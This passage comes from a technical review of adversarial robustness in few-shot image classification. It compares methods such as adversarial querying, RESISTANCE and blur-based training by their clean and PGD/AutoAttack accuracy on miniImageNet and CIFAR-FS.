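*Defensive Few-shot Learning* itself offers mixed evidence for the premise about distributions, which implies that ordinary adversarial training on the auxiliary classes will not make a network robust on new ones. Adversarial training without episodes raised robust accuracy on new classes from 21.54% to 38.19%, so a good deal of robustness did transfer.

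Adding episodes gave a further 16.8 points with DN4 but much less with other few-shot methods. ProtoNet, which assigns a query to the class with the nearest average feature vector, gained 2.5 points, from 36.58% to 39.05%. DeepEMD, which compares local features as DN4 does, gained 0.7. A likely reason is that the non-episodic network learned its features for an ordinary 64-class classifier, and Li and colleagues attached DN4's matching rule only at test time. Episodes train the features for the matching rule, so the large gain with DN4 may have little to do with the distribution of tasks. In the 2019 version, adding episodes to DN4 raised robust accuracy by only one point at the same test budget, though clean accuracy rose by nearly 15.

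Goldblum and colleagues also favour episodes. Their method, adversarial querying (AQ), adapts the network to the clean support set, attacks the query images, and updates the original weights so that the adapted network classifies the attacked queries correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{A(\theta,S)}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $A(\theta, S)$ is the set of weights after adaptation. On five-shot miniImageNet tasks with a few-shot method called R2-D2, AQ reached 31.52% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A network with the same architecture, adversarially trained on all the auxiliary classes at once, reached 25.33%. The gap in clean accuracy was larger, with 57.87% for AQ and 39.13% for the other network.

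The robustness has to come from the auxiliary stage. When Goldblum and colleagues adversarially trained an undefended network only while adapting it to the support set, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%. Attacking the support images as well as the queries during episodic training made five-shot accuracy slightly worse. Adapting only the last layer improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, reached the opposite conclusion about episodes. Their method has three steps:

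1. Train an ordinary classifier on all the auxiliary classes with PGD adversarial training, and keep a running average of its weights.
2. Freeze the feature extractor. For each support image with features $z$, find the two auxiliary classes with the nearest average features, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and compute $(z+\mu_1+\mu_2)/3$. Average the results for the images of each new class to get its centre.
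3. Assign each query to the class whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to its features.

The auxiliary classes correct for an unrepresentative support image by pulling the new class's centre towards similar, well-sampled classes. On five-shot tasks at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 33.41% robust accuracy on miniImageNet, against 32.18% for AQ. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100 (39.13% against 34.24%), and on CUB (44.33% against 37.10%).

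The miniImageNet result depended on averaging the weights. Without averaging, the method reached 30.42%, less than AQ. The comparison does not include AQ with averaged weights, so it does not establish that training on episodes is inferior. The results still show that a robust classifier trained on classes with many labelled examples can be adapted to new classes without any further attacks.

An existing few-shot method uses the statistics of the auxiliary classes to generate synthetic feature vectors for each new class, then trains a classifier on them. Replacing the last two steps with this method, while keeping the same averaged network, reduced five-shot robust accuracy to 19.49%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that the classifier becomes biased towards the generated features, which are all clean. Adversarial training cannot correct this bias because the generated features have no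 underlying images to perturb.

The approach also works with training that gives provable guarantees. On one-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, a network trained this way had 37.72% clean accuracy, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash proved 23.25% of its answers correct under every perturbation up to 8/255. At least some robustness therefore transfers to new classes, and gradient masking cannot explain it.

*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues) used AutoAttack to compare its own method, RESISTANCE, with earlier defences. The tests were on five-shot tasks with a ResNet-12 at 8/255. The earlier defences included DFSL, from "Defensive Few-shot Learning", and GR, from *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022). GR learns robust features from the auxiliary classes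 without sampling few-shot tasks.

| Method | miniImageNet clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 64.47% | 25.72% | 65.78% | 41.56% |
| GR | 64.60% | 47.59% | 66.99% | 50.91% |
| DFSL | 64.95% | 46.50% | 65.84% | 50.64% |
| RESISTANCE | 68.79% | 50.52% | 74.83% | 58.76% |

DFSL performed well in this test, at a budget three times that of its original FGSM experiments. But GR did equally well without episodic training, which makes it hard to argue that few-shot robustness requires it. The table reports DFSL only as a whole, so it does not show which consistency term is responsible for the result.

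RESISTANCE combines both kinds of training. One network learns from episodes, a second learns to classify all the auxiliary classes, and a third holds a running average of their weights, which the method regularly copies back to the other two. On CIFAR-FS, joining two episodic networks this way gave 46.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and joining two ordinary classifiers gave 51.17%. Joining one of each gave 58.76%, so the two kinds of training seem to teach the network different things.

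### Which of these methods use a consistency term

AQ and Subramanya and Pirsiavash's method have no consistency term by default, but both papers tested one. Goldblum and colleagues replaced AQ's loss on the query images with the TRADES loss, using R2-D2 on five-shot tasks:

| Loss on the queries | miniImageNet clean | PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-FS clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
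| TRADES, β = 1 | 56.02% | 30.96% | 66.29% | 45.59% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 51.51% | 32.30% | 61.41% | 46.54% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 34.29% | 22.04% | 58.32% | 45.89% |

The largest gain in robust accuracy was 1.7 points, and it came with a 7.8-point drop in clean accuracy. At $\beta = 6$, the usual weight for CIFAR-10, both accuracies fell sharply on miniImageNet. A weight that suits a large classification problem may therefore be much too high for few-shot episodes.

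Subramanya and Pirsiavash used TRADES in the auxiliary stage instead. With a four-layer network on five-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, it raised clean accuracy from 53.52% to 56.99% and robust accuracy from 39.09% to 39.48%. The robust gain is within the margin of error. The clean gain is larger and opposite to Goldblum and colleagues' result, so the term's effect seems to depend on the stage where it is used.

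RESISTANCE trains two networks, both with a KL consistency term in a loss of the same form as TRADES. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues kept this term in every version they compared, so their experiments do not measure its contribution. Ordinary TRADES-style training on the auxiliary classes gave 45.84% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-FS, 13 points less than the full method, so most of the improvement came from how they combined the networks and started the attacks.

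*Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on blurred copies of images that keep only the low frequencies, because adversarial perturbations tend to affect fine detail. The consistency term rewards cosine similarity between the network's logits for a blurred copy and a normally trained teacher's logits for the original. The blurring starts mild and gradually increases during training. Training generates no adversarial examples and takes about a fifth as long as AQ.

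Nayak and colleagues report that on one-shot CIFAR-FS tasks this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 62.05 points over an undefended baseline. RESISTANCE, which trains on multi-step attacks, reached only 41.57% on the same kind of task. There are two reasons to doubt that the difference reflects better protection. First, the method adapts the network using the support set and the unlabelled query images, which are clean versions of the test images. Second, the final classifier averages predictions over several blurred copies of each image, but the paper defines adversarial examples as images that fool the underlying network. An attack on the whole procedure, including the blurring and averaging, might do much more damage.

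Such high robustness is also surprising given earlier results. Stability training, which also uses no adversarial examples, gave almost no robustness to PGD. Goldblum and colleagues tried two defences that clean up an image before few-shot classification. One used an image generator and was much less accurate than AQ on both clean and attacked images. The other used a noise filter and a sharpening network and gave little robustness.
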